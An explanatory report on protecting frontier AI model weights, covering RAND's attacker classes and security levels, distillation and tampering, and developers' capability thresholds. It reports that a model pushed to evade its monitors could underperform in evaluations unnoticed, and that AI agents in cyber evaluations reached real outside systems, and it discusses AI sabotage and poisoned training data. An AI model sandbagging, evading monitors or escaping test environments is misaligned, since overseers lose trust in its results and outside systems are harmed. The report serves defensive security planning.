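# Risk-based cybersecurity for frontier AI model weights and infrastructure

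## What an AI developer has to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. Their security teams protect those models, and the knowledge and machines behind them, against people who would steal them, alter them or use them without permission. Much of this work is the same as at any technology company, such as managing passwords, updating software and employing security guards. It differs in how much damage the loss of a single set of files could do, and in who might want those files, from hobbyists to the intelligence services of the largest states. A risk-based approach matches the strength of protection to the harm a given model could do if misused and to the attackers likely to target it.

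An AI developer has to protect the files that hold its model's weights, the numbers the model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers, combines them with billions of weights in a very long calculation, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the output is good. Anyone who has the weights and knows how to arrange them can run the model without its developer.

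### The weights and the other assets

RAND, a nonprofit research organization in the United States, focused its 2024 study *Securing AI Model Weights* on these files because they are the product of all the computing power, data and research that go into training. It cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so the money spent training GPT-4 would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs the model's architecture, which specifies how the weights fit together, but RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights and thought an attacker might infer it from them.

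Every use of a model requires a copy of its weights on a working machine, so a developer cannot simply lock the weights away. The training computers hold copies while the model learns. Researchers load copies to test the trained model or to fine-tune it (train it further on a narrower set of examples). Staff run the model for their own work. Customers send requests and receive answers through an API (application programming interface), while the weights stay on the developer's side. In an on-premises deployment, a separate organization runs the model independently. RAND asks for protection in all five settings.

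Even under a restrictive sharing policy, more than one company can hold the weights. OpenAI said in October 2023 that it shared unreleased weights only with its partner Microsoft and gave others API access, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate attack route, because a thief who cannot get past the defenses around the public service may find the same weights on a neglected test server. Frontier weights fill terabytes, which makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block.

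The other assets are harder to contain. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that algorithmic insights, the methods and know-how that make models better, can leak in a conversation and help a thief with later models as well. Training code contains many of those insights, and many engineers need to work with it. Training data often comes from public websites or commercial sellers, so the developer never had exclusive control of it. The computing infrastructure is itself worth stealing, and it also gives a thief access to everything else.

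### Why a stolen copy is worse than stolen access

Criminals already steal the use of AI models. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an AI agent that attackers built to take over exposed models and use them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The owner of a hijacked model pays the bill, and the attackers may use it to harm other people. But the owner still controls the machine and can close the connection and change the passwords.

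A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model without connecting to the developer's servers, which avoids the filters and monitoring there. Many limits on content and use are instead in the weights themselves, where anyone with the file can edit them, according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how people remove safeguards from open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, by retraining the model on harmful examples, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses or undoing the earlier safety training. These methods would be no harder to use on a stolen model.

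The developer cannot get back a copy of its model weights once someone else has it. Hosting sites can take down a published file, which stops casual users, but copies on private machines remain. The developer can also fix a newly found flaw in a hosted model for every user at once, but it cannot fix copies that others hold.

Distillation falls between stealing access to a model and stealing its weight file. The attacker sends a model many requests and trains a new model on the answers. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency warned that six China-based firms had done this on an industrial scale to the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The OECD incident-monitor entry *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms of Systematic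 Theft of AI Models* (2026) names Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the accused. The attacker does not obtain the weight file, and the developer has a chance to spot the traffic and cut off the accounts. Still, the attacker has full control of the resulting imitation, and RAND counts distillation among the ways to steal a model.

How much a thief gains from stealing a model depends on which models are freely available. *AI Security Priorities* warns that a successful theft could wipe out "potentially years of technological advantage". That looks high for weights alone, because Bengio and colleagues put the best closed models less than one year ahead of the best open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks. A stolen model may therefore lose much of its rarity within months. Theft is most dangerous just after a model acquires a harmful ability that no public model has, before defenders have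 had time to prepare.

### Theft, tampering and misuse from inside

The RAND study covers only theft, which is one of several harms. An attacker who can write to a developer's systems could also change the weights, training data or code so that the model behaves in ways its developer and users don't expect. RAND says that protecting a model's integrity and availability matters, but puts both outside the study's scope. Meeting one of RAND's levels is therefore some evidence that a company can prevent theft, but much less evidence that it can prevent sabotage.

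The same break-in can allow both theft and tampering. Operation Aurora, a hacking campaign made public in 2010, took trade secrets from Google and other American companies, and RAND cites a *Wired* report that the intruders could also have altered source code. Tampering can also be a means of theft. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues raise the possibility that an adversary could plant data in a training set so that the finished model reveals company secrets in response to a trigger.

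An insider could misuse a model without copying or changing it. For example, an employee with access to an unfiltered version could ask it for help that the company refuses to customers. Tools that look for large outgoing files would not detect this. RAND's level 3 measures touch on this risk by calling for the developer to avoid any interaction with the model that bypasses monitoring or constraints.

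### RAND's attackers and security levels

Companies, governments and journalists need a common way to describe how secure a model is, and most of them use the one from the 2024 study. The study draws on interviews with 32 people, including security staff at frontier AI companies, national security officials and insider-threat specialists. It lists 38 attack vectors (distinct ways to get closer to the weights) in nine categories.

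| Category | Vectors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | 4 | Attacking software that nobody has updated |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Tricking an employee into giving up a password |
| Undermining the access control system | 4 | A hidden backdoor in a security product |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | A less secure second copy of the weights |
| AI-specific attacks | 5 | Distillation |
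| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reading secrets from a device's stray emissions |
| Unauthorized physical access | 7 | An armed break-in |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Corrupting code that the developer builds on |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribing an employee |

Most of these attacks have already been carried out. Each attack vector listed met at least one of three criteria: there was evidence of its successful use, most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or several experts reported cases that were never made public. Some attacks are cheap. For example, a USB cable that gives an attacker full remote control of a device cost $180.

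The study also sorts attacks into five classes of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind them. It defines each security level, SL1 to SL5, by the class of attack it should stop. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprinted both sets of definitions unchanged in 2026.

| Attacker class | Resources for one operation, at most | Matching security level | An attacker it should stop |
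|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur | One person with limited skill, several days, $1,000 | SL1 can likely thwart amateur attempts | A hobbyist hacker |
| OC2, professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 can likely thwart most opportunistic professional efforts | A freelance hacker looking for easy targets |
| OC3, crime syndicate or insider | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million; or one insider with far less money and real access | SL3 can likely thwart syndicates or insiders | A disgruntled employee |
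| OC4, standard state operation | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources such as legal cover | SL4 can likely thwart most standard operations by leading institutions | An intelligence agency on a routine job |
| OC5, top-priority state operation | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | SL5 could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations | A leading state that has made these weights a national priority |

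The classes describe operations, and the same state can mount more than one kind. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year, and that only a handful of targets face an OC5 operation. The wording of the security level definitions also weakens toward the top of the scale, from "can likely thwart" to "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". In 2024 RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with existing means, and later work on an SL5 standard takes that judgment as its starting point.

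To connect attackers with defenses, the experts rated the feasibility of each attack vector for each class of attacker from 1 to 5. Each rating represents the chance of a single operation succeeding against an average technology company with only SL1 protections. If a vector scores above 1 for a class, the defense against it belongs in that class's security level or a lower one. Eight vectors scored 1 for the three lower classes and higher for states, so a company preparing only for criminals could reasonably ignore them.

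The ratings concern single attempts, so they understate the risk to a company that many groups attack. If 20 groups each make one independent attempt with a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 88 percent.

For each level, RAND lists a benchmark, the minimum measures it expects a system at that level to have. Each level includes all the measures from the levels below it. RAND says the benchmarks are not a complete standard or a compliance regime. Meeting the SL3 benchmark is evidence that a system would stop a crime syndicate, but a determined test could still show that it wouldn't.

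The evidence is much stronger for the lower security levels than for the higher ones. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3. Their views on SL4 and SL5 hardly overlapped. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously slow an OC5 operation. The published ratings fall roughly in the middle of these opinions, so "SL4" is an informed estimate of what stops a state.

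### Ideas borrowed from ordinary security

Defense in depth, one of four older ideas behind all of these measures, means putting several independent barriers between an attacker and the target, so that one failure is not enough to let the attacker through. RAND asks for two independent layers at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. Independence matters more than the number of layers. If two independent barriers each fail one time in ten, both will fail one time in a hundred. But if the same administrator's password opens both, the second adds almost nothing. Layers on one route also do not protect another, so strong network security does not help against a bribed technician.

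Least privilege means giving each person and program only the access that the task requires. A researcher who only needs to query a model doesn't need access to the file containing its weights. RAND includes the principle at SL1, its lowest security level, and the breach of the password manager LastPass shows why such a basic level needs it. That attack started with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, although a fix had been available for more than two years. An intruder who gets in this way gains all of the employee's access.

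An insider is anyone with legitimate access, such as an employee, a contractor or a cloud provider's staff. RAND's experts disagreed about much else, but they generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, and RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Measures against insiders also work against outsiders who have taken over an employee's account, since both use the same valid login.

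A zero-day is a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it, so no patch exists. Attackers reportedly used Heartbleed, a bug in software that encrypts much of the internet's traffic, for months before its disclosure in 2014, and many systems remained vulnerable long after the fix came out. A capable hacker may find one zero-day, but a strong state may hold many at once, and RAND treats access to large numbers of them as a separate attack vector. Prompt updating does not protect against unreported flaws, but the defender can reduce the attack surface, meaning the parts of a system that an attacker can reach, and plan on the assumption that some barrier will fail.

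### The public record on theft

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and public reporting up to early December 2026 appears to contain none since. The latest coverage, in EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) and Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026), relays a *Financial Times* report that puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Both articles discuss what could follow if someone stole the models, but neither reports a theft.

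RAND knew of one leading model that had leaked irretrievably, and of a second that arguably had. It cited reports on a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model in January 2024. Hackers have also stolen other things from AI companies. One group got into Microsoft's email systems, and an earlier one, Lapsus$, stole some of the company's source code.

The lack of a confirmed theft is weak evidence that none has happened. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing goes missing. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A state that held stolen weights would have good reason to use them quietly, and a company that discovered the theft might prefer not to announce it.

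The lack of public reports is only weak evidence that no state has stolen a frontier model's weights. Suppose, for illustration, that an observer starts with a 30 percent belief that such a theft has happened, and thinks it would have had a 20 percent chance of becoming public by now. Hearing nothing should lower that belief only to about 26 percent. A criminal group that published or sold a stolen frontier model would probably have drawn attention, so the lack of reports is fair evidence that this has not yet happened on any scale.

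## Deciding how much security a model needs

Protecting every model against every attacker would take a great deal of money and research time, and most models would not make a thief much more dangerous. The leading companies therefore tie protection to what a model can do. Each has a policy that lists dangerous abilities, sets a capability threshold for each, and states what the company will do when a model reaches it. The AI safety nonprofit METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later listed twelve developers with such policies.

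### From a dangerous ability to a security level

A company starts by naming the model abilities it considers dangerous. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks an ability if the company can measure it, can trace a plausible route from it to harm, and expects the harm to be severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. Harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses, and new if nobody could have caused it with the tools of 2021. OpenAI currently tracks three abilities: helping to make biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and improving AI itself. It doesn't include nuclear weapons, partly because it cannot fully study them outside a classified setting.

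The company then sets a threshold that describes whom the model could help and with what. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), for example, a model reaches the CBRN-3 threshold if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The kind of person a model would help also determines which thieves matter. A state weapons program has its own scientists, so it gains little from a model that helps undergraduates. At this threshold, Anthropic therefore required protection against criminals and terrorists, but not against a state that targets the company specifically. This assumes the thief will also be the user. But a state might steal a model for commercial reasons and then lose control of its copy, so a company should treat this level of protection as a minimum.

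The developer then tests the model. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic ran full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute (which counts better algorithms as well as more computing power) or after six months of smaller improvements. Testers used a version of the model without its safety training, since a thief could remove that training, and gave it the tools and extra fine-tuning that a realistic attacker could provide. They also forecast how much the model might improve before the next round of tests. OpenAI treats each test result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding ways to improve a finished model's performance.

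If Anthropic could not show that a model fell well short of a threshold, it had to treat the threshold as crossed and apply the protection listed for it. When that protection was not ready, Anthropic could use a temporary measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no such measure worked, it would delete the weights. It would also not train an equally or more capable model until the security was in place.

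Anthropic and OpenAI both leave these decisions to their own executives. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer decide and then inform the board. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the company's leadership can decide without its recommendation, and the board can reverse the decision.

### Anthropic's if-then levels

Anthropic adopted its first policy in September 2023. In its announcement of the third version, Anthropic (2026) describes the original as a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain level of ability, the company had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic wrote out ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly blank, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about stronger models. It also hoped that a firm rule would push its own staff to build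 safeguards in time and that rivals would copy the policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months.

By spring 2025 the policy had four thresholds. CBRN-3 required ASL-3 protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic expected to require ASL-4 for CBRN-4, the threshold at which a model substantially helps a state program of moderate means. A model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic required ASL-3 security. A model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress required at least ASL-4 security, meaning protection against theft by states, and Anthropic expected that it might need more.

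In May 2025 Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time. The security half of the standard is meant to protect against activist hackers, criminal and terrorist groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programs that use broad, untargeted techniques. It excludes about ten non-state groups with state-level resources and any state that targets Anthropic specifically. The attackers it covers are close to RAND's OC3 class, which includes crime syndicates. The controls include a second person's approval for access to the weights. Anthropic later judged that it had implemented the standard at reasonable cost, which is fair evidence that an if-then rule can produce real security work at this level.

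### The insider exception

On May 14, 2025, while all its models were still at ASL-2, Anthropic narrowed the insider threat that ASL-3 had to cover. Its policy had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Version 2.2 of the policy excluded both sophisticated insiders and state-compromised insiders.

In this policy, "sophisticated" refers to an insider's access, not skill. Anthropic defines basic insider risk as risk from people with neither permanent nor temporary access to the systems that process model weights. Anyone who has permanent access, or can request temporary access, is a sophisticated insider. The standard therefore doesn't cover theft by an engineer whose job involves the weights, even if the attempt is unskilled.

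Anthropic gave its reasons in a change log reprinted in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). At CBRN-3, it feared that many people would gain access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around a model's safeguards on almost any request, was more likely to cause this than theft. It also argued that the few employees able to steal the weights did not significantly affect the risk. For the automated research threshold, it worried mainly about AI systems committing sabotage inside the company, which requires no theft.

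The point about numbers is the weakest of these, because one employee who publishes the weights would give everyone a model without safeguards. RAND's SL3 covers an insider with real access, so ASL-3 demands less protection against insiders than SL3 does. Anyone who treats the two labels as equivalent will overestimate the protection against Anthropic's own staff.

### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic thought the upper levels of its policy would be very hard to meet alone, and might be impossible without collective action. It cited RAND's judgment that SL5 was not yet possible and would probably need help from the national security community. It also argued that if one careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided this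 would defeat the purpose of the policy.

In 2023, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on February 24, 2026, instead separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations describe what would keep catastrophic risk low if every frontier developer followed them, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

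Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving what it calls highly capable models, which cross its threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither promise applies when several companies are close together and one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases, but has not promised to.

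Anthropic now also publishes safety goals and, every three to six months, a Risk Report that compares its protections with its recommendations. The company is more candid about what one company can achieve, but a test result no longer automatically determines the required level of security, so outsiders have less to hold Anthropic to.

### Three hypothetical models in the current table

Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, 2026, has four thresholds.

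| What the model can do | Anthropic's own plan | Security in its industry recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons | Apply protections as strong as ASL-3 to more uses; advise policymakers on early detection | Roughly SL4 |
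| Use its access and autonomy to commit sabotage that raises the odds of a later catastrophe | Report on the models' behavior, the monitoring and the remaining risk | Internal divisions, code review and monitoring of AI systems, with no SL level |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate research in key fields, starting with AI | Research stronger security; keep central logs of AI development; obtain external review | Roughly SL4, plus limits on insiders up to the chief executive |

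Suppose a developer that follows the industry recommendations trains three models in turn. The first can guide someone with a biology degree through making a known weapon. The developer has to argue convincingly that the model will not make individuals and small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, whether they use the product or steal the weights. To guard against theft, the developer probably needs central control over outside applications and software updates, which opportunistic thieves often exploit. Anthropic expects to meet this recommendation.

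The developer's next model can do the work of one of the few hundred specialists who could develop a new weapon at least as harmful as COVID-19. The people most likely to misuse it are a team with recent PhDs and millions of dollars, who could also pay for a serious attempt to steal it, so Anthropic's recommendation rises to roughly SL4. Anthropic adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible agreement to follow the same rules. For its own model of this kind, Anthropic still promises only protection at least as strong as ASL-3, which is about one RAND level below its recommendation.

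The third model automates AI research. Anthropic considers its threshold for this capability met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which it defines as within a factor of five. It also considers the threshold met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and progress seems likely to accelerate further.

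Doubling the rate means making two years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal period, so effective compute grows by 3 × 3, or ninefold. At double the rate, it would grow by 9 × 9, or 81-fold, in the same time. Doubling researchers' productivity might not achieve this, because progress does not rise in proportion to research effort. In July 2026, Anthropic clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools only keep progress steady by offsetting other factors that would slow it down.

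For this third model, Anthropic recommends protection against thieves, including teams backed by leading states, but again suggests only about SL4. SL4 is not meant to stop a leading state's top-priority operations, and a model that can automate AI research could easily become the target of such an operation. In its 2025 policy, Anthropic allowed for this by calling the equivalent level a minimum.

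On November 10, 2026, Anthropic said in its amended S-1, the filing US companies submit before selling shares to the public, that it had met the automated research threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones, which the wording "observe or expect" allows. The statement does not oblige Anthropic to reach SL4, because SL4 appears only among the industry recommendations. It does make the company's own plan for this threshold relevant, including the external review. The promises about delay would also apply if any current model counts as highly capable, but that is less clear.

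### How other companies set their tiers

OpenAI and Meta both divide models into tiers by the harm the models could enable. The descriptions below come from the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework and version 2 of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

| Tier | What triggers it | Security response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | The model helps novices create known biological or chemical threats, automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or is worth a capable engineering assistant to every researcher | A published list of security practices |
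| OpenAI, Critical | The model enables a highly dangerous new biological threat, attacks many well-defended systems without human help, or improves itself fully automatically | Halt further development until the company has specified a Critical standard |
| Meta, Moderate or lower | The model could not substantially contribute to any of the catastrophic scenarios | Depends on how Meta plans to release the model |
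| Meta, High | Deployment could substantially contribute to such a scenario | Tighter access to the weights and protection against tampering and exfiltration |
| Meta, Critical | Further development could itself contribute, or deployment would uniquely enable a scenario and Meta cannot reduce the risk | Tighter access to the weights, as far as practical |

Neither company names a class of attacker that its security should stop. OpenAI's list for High models includes layered defenses, strict access limits, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits to protect against "external and internal adversaries". When Meta considers who might misuse a model, it distinguishes states from other actors and skilled people from unskilled ones, but it does not make these distinctions when it considers who might steal one. An auditor could check whether either company has adopted its listed measures, but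 could not tell from the documents whether those measures would keep out an intelligence agency.

Meta's security wording is also weaker at its highest tier, Critical, where the company promises to prevent tampering and exfiltration only where "technically feasible and commercially practicable". The High tier has no such condition. Meta acknowledges that the strictest limits on access to the weights are incompatible with active development, which requires many people to work with the model.

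OpenAI can lower its requirements if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Like Anthropic in its argument for version 3, OpenAI makes some of its protection depend on what rivals do.

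Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, uses critical capability levels, the points at which a model could pose severe risks without further protection. In April 2026 the company added tracked capability levels in some areas and a stricter security standard called Security Level 2+. A review of the update, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes both additions but finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment, with limited accountability to outsiders.

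These policies also have to cover models that a company uses only internally, because its most capable model, the one a thief would most want, may be used internally for months before release. OpenAI's framework applies to internal AI agents that substantially advance the frontier, and at the Critical tier it applies during development whether or not the company plans a release. OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements, covers internal models only "in some cases". Meta regularly assesses the risks of internal use and gives authorities a summary where appropriate. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework extended safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models with advanced AI research abilities (Google DeepMind, 2025). Anthropic's Risk Reports cover internal models that pose significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than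 earlier ones, including any that the company uses for large-scale autonomous research.

### When the tests stop measuring the ability

A test can show that a model is below a threshold only while the model still fails it. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing did not prove that the risk was high either, because answering questions about a weapon is not the same as making one. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to settle the question, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had arrived by the time it was finished.

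OpenAI had a similar problem measuring how well its models can carry out cyberattacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. A perfect score does not show how far the model's ability extends beyond the test, and OpenAI also suspected contamination, meaning that the answers might have been in the model's training data. It therefore built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than the previous model, and it also found and used two zero-days that were not part of the test.

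Testers can also fail to bring out a model's full ability. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) says that some of its 2024 tests left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several answers. It considered the risk of a serious underestimate low. A newer problem is that a model might deliberately do badly. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) found that when researchers pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform in evaluations without the monitors noticing. This weakens any argument that rests on a low score, though it does not show that Astra underperforms on its own. OpenAI's framework allows for the problem by using a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

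The usual response is to treat a model as dangerous when tests cannot show that it isn't. This protects against missing a threshold, but the decision still depends on judgment. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that this was becoming harder to rule out and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. A company under commercial pressure could in good faith reach the answer that suits it, and an outsider would have no test score to challenge it with.

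### When a model crosses a threshold before the security is ready

OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached the Critical tier. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. OpenAI began adding isolated test environments, stronger encryption and other protections for the weights, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. The weights already existed by then, so a model that may have had Critical abilities had spent some time under weaker protection.

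OpenAI was also dealing with an incident in which AI agents running a cyber evaluation had compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Astra was not involved. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On August 18, its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra workloads remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28, confirmed on September 1 that Astra was Critical, and released it two days later.

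The threshold clearly affected what OpenAI did, since the company accepted what it called great cost and delays. But the framework called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified a Critical standard, and OpenAI instead wrote and built much of the added security while some development continued. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described three measures as part of the company's regular process: sandboxes (closed environments that limit what a model can reach) for models in research, and alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use.

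Anthropic's position in November 2026 was similar in that it had met a threshold for which it recommends roughly SL4, while the *Financial Times* report put both companies at or just below SL3. Its 2025 policy would have restricted further training if security fell short at the equivalent threshold. Version 3 of the policy instead requires Anthropic to describe the gap and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risk.

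Faster progress makes this problem worse. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, the fourfold increase that triggered Anthropic's full tests in 2025 takes between seven and eight months. At 81-fold a year, it takes less than four. An 18-month security project would then have to start more than four testing intervals before the model that requires it.

Companies can start security work before a model reaches a capability threshold by acting on early signs. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic aimed to be at or near ASL-3 security once a model could handle a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. OpenAI starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, without waiting for a formal decision, and Google DeepMind applies some protections before a model reaches a critical level. Starting early is much less useful if a company hasn't decided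 which protections to build. Anthropic dropped its plan for ASL-4 before defining it, and OpenAI had published no Critical security standard when its tests first pointed to that tier.

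## Writing the threat model and revising it as models improve

A capability threshold sets roughly how strong a model's protection should be, but the security team still has to work out where an attacker would get in. It does this in a threat model, a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which routes they could take. Mistakes in this account carry over into the defenses, because a company rarely protects against an attack that its threat model leaves out.

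### Assets, attackers and routes

The team first lists what it has to protect and where each item is. Each copy of the model weights gets its own entry, because a copy on a training cluster and one on a researcher's test server have different defenses, and a thief needs only one copy. The training code, customer data and computing clusters also get their own entries.

The threat model next describes the attackers. A company can start from RAND's five classes of attacker, but it also needs to record what each attacker wants. A crime group might sell access to a stolen model, an activist might publish it, and a state might use it quietly for years. These aims affect which asset is at risk and how soon anyone would notice the theft.

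RAND's 38 attack vectors make a good first checklist of routes. For each route and attacker, the team estimates how likely one serious attempt would be to succeed against its current defenses. It can't copy RAND's ratings, because they assume an average technology company with only basic security. The table gives invented ratings for an imaginary developer. Low means a chance of success below 1 percent, medium 1 to 10 percent, and high more than 10 percent.

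| Route | Crime group | Employee with access to the weights | Routine state operation | The company's own AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the weights from the training cluster | Low | High | Medium | Low |
| Copy the weights from a forgotten test server | Medium | High | High | Medium |
| Exploit a connection to an outside testing company | Medium | Low | High | High |

This developer should start with the forgotten test server, because every attacker's chance of success there is rated above low and deleting the copy takes almost no effort. It also couldn't claim to withstand a routine state operation, however well it protects the training cluster, because the state has two easier routes. The team should note beside each rating what it is based on, such as a recent attack exercise, an expert's opinion or a guess, so that whoever revises the document knows which ratings to check first.

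A rating is easier to defend if the team breaks it into parts. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) divides the threat from employees, and from AI systems that misbehave on their own, into means, motive and opportunity. For an employee, evidence on motive includes background checks and past security violations, and evidence on opportunity includes how many people have each level of access. For an AI system, evidence on motive can come from past cheating and from honeypot tests, which give the model a tempting chance to misbehave. Harm requires all three, so a company can reduce the risk by removing the opportunity even when it can't measure the motive.

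The same guide recommends giving regulators the part about employees in confidence, because publishing a list of defenses could help a malicious employee. Outsiders judging a company's public threat model should therefore expect gaps on this subject and ask who has seen the full version.

### What the threat model leaves out

No company can prepare for every attack, so its threat model needs to list what it excludes and why. Delaney and colleagues exclude outside hackers from their guide, except those who work with an insider, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a public one. Giving the reason allows readers to challenge it. This one covers how hard the theft would be but not how much the thief would gain, and Delaney and colleagues expect internal models to become more attractive targets if companies hold back their best ones. The exclusion suits a guide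 on internal use, but it would be a serious gap in a company's full threat model.

The threat model should also record who accepted each exclusion and what condition would end it. For example, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 standard based on the harms it expected at two capability thresholds, so a model with other dangerous abilities would need a new argument for excluding them.

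Unwritten exclusions are more dangerous because nobody reviews them. Developers test hacking ability in practice environments full of made-up companies, and Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) acknowledges that these can seem low-risk because nothing inside them is real. The company's large security effort that spring missed evaluations, and "third-party evaluations above all", according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Models then reached real companies' systems from such an environment. A team can look for gaps like this by asking, for each system that runs a capable model, what would happen if the team's main assumption about that system, such as "it has no internet connection", were false.

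### What a stronger model is worth to a thief

A thief who steals for money compares the cost of an attack with its average return, so a more valuable model can make an attack worthwhile even if the developer's defenses stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack costs $20 million and has a 10 percent chance of success. If the stolen model is worth $100 million, the average return is $10 million, and the thief loses $10 million on average. If the model is worth $1 billion, the average return is $100 million, and the thief gains $80 million on average.

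The attack breaks even when the model's value equals the attack's cost divided by its chance of success, which here is $200 million. Once a model is worth more than that, the developer has to make the attack more expensive or less likely to work. For the $1 billion model, that means lowering the chance of success below 2 percent or raising the cost above $100 million.

The model's value is the hardest number to estimate. It depends mainly on how far the model is ahead of freely available ones and on whether the thief has the computers to run it. The value can therefore fall as well as rise, and a rival's model release is a reason to recalculate it.

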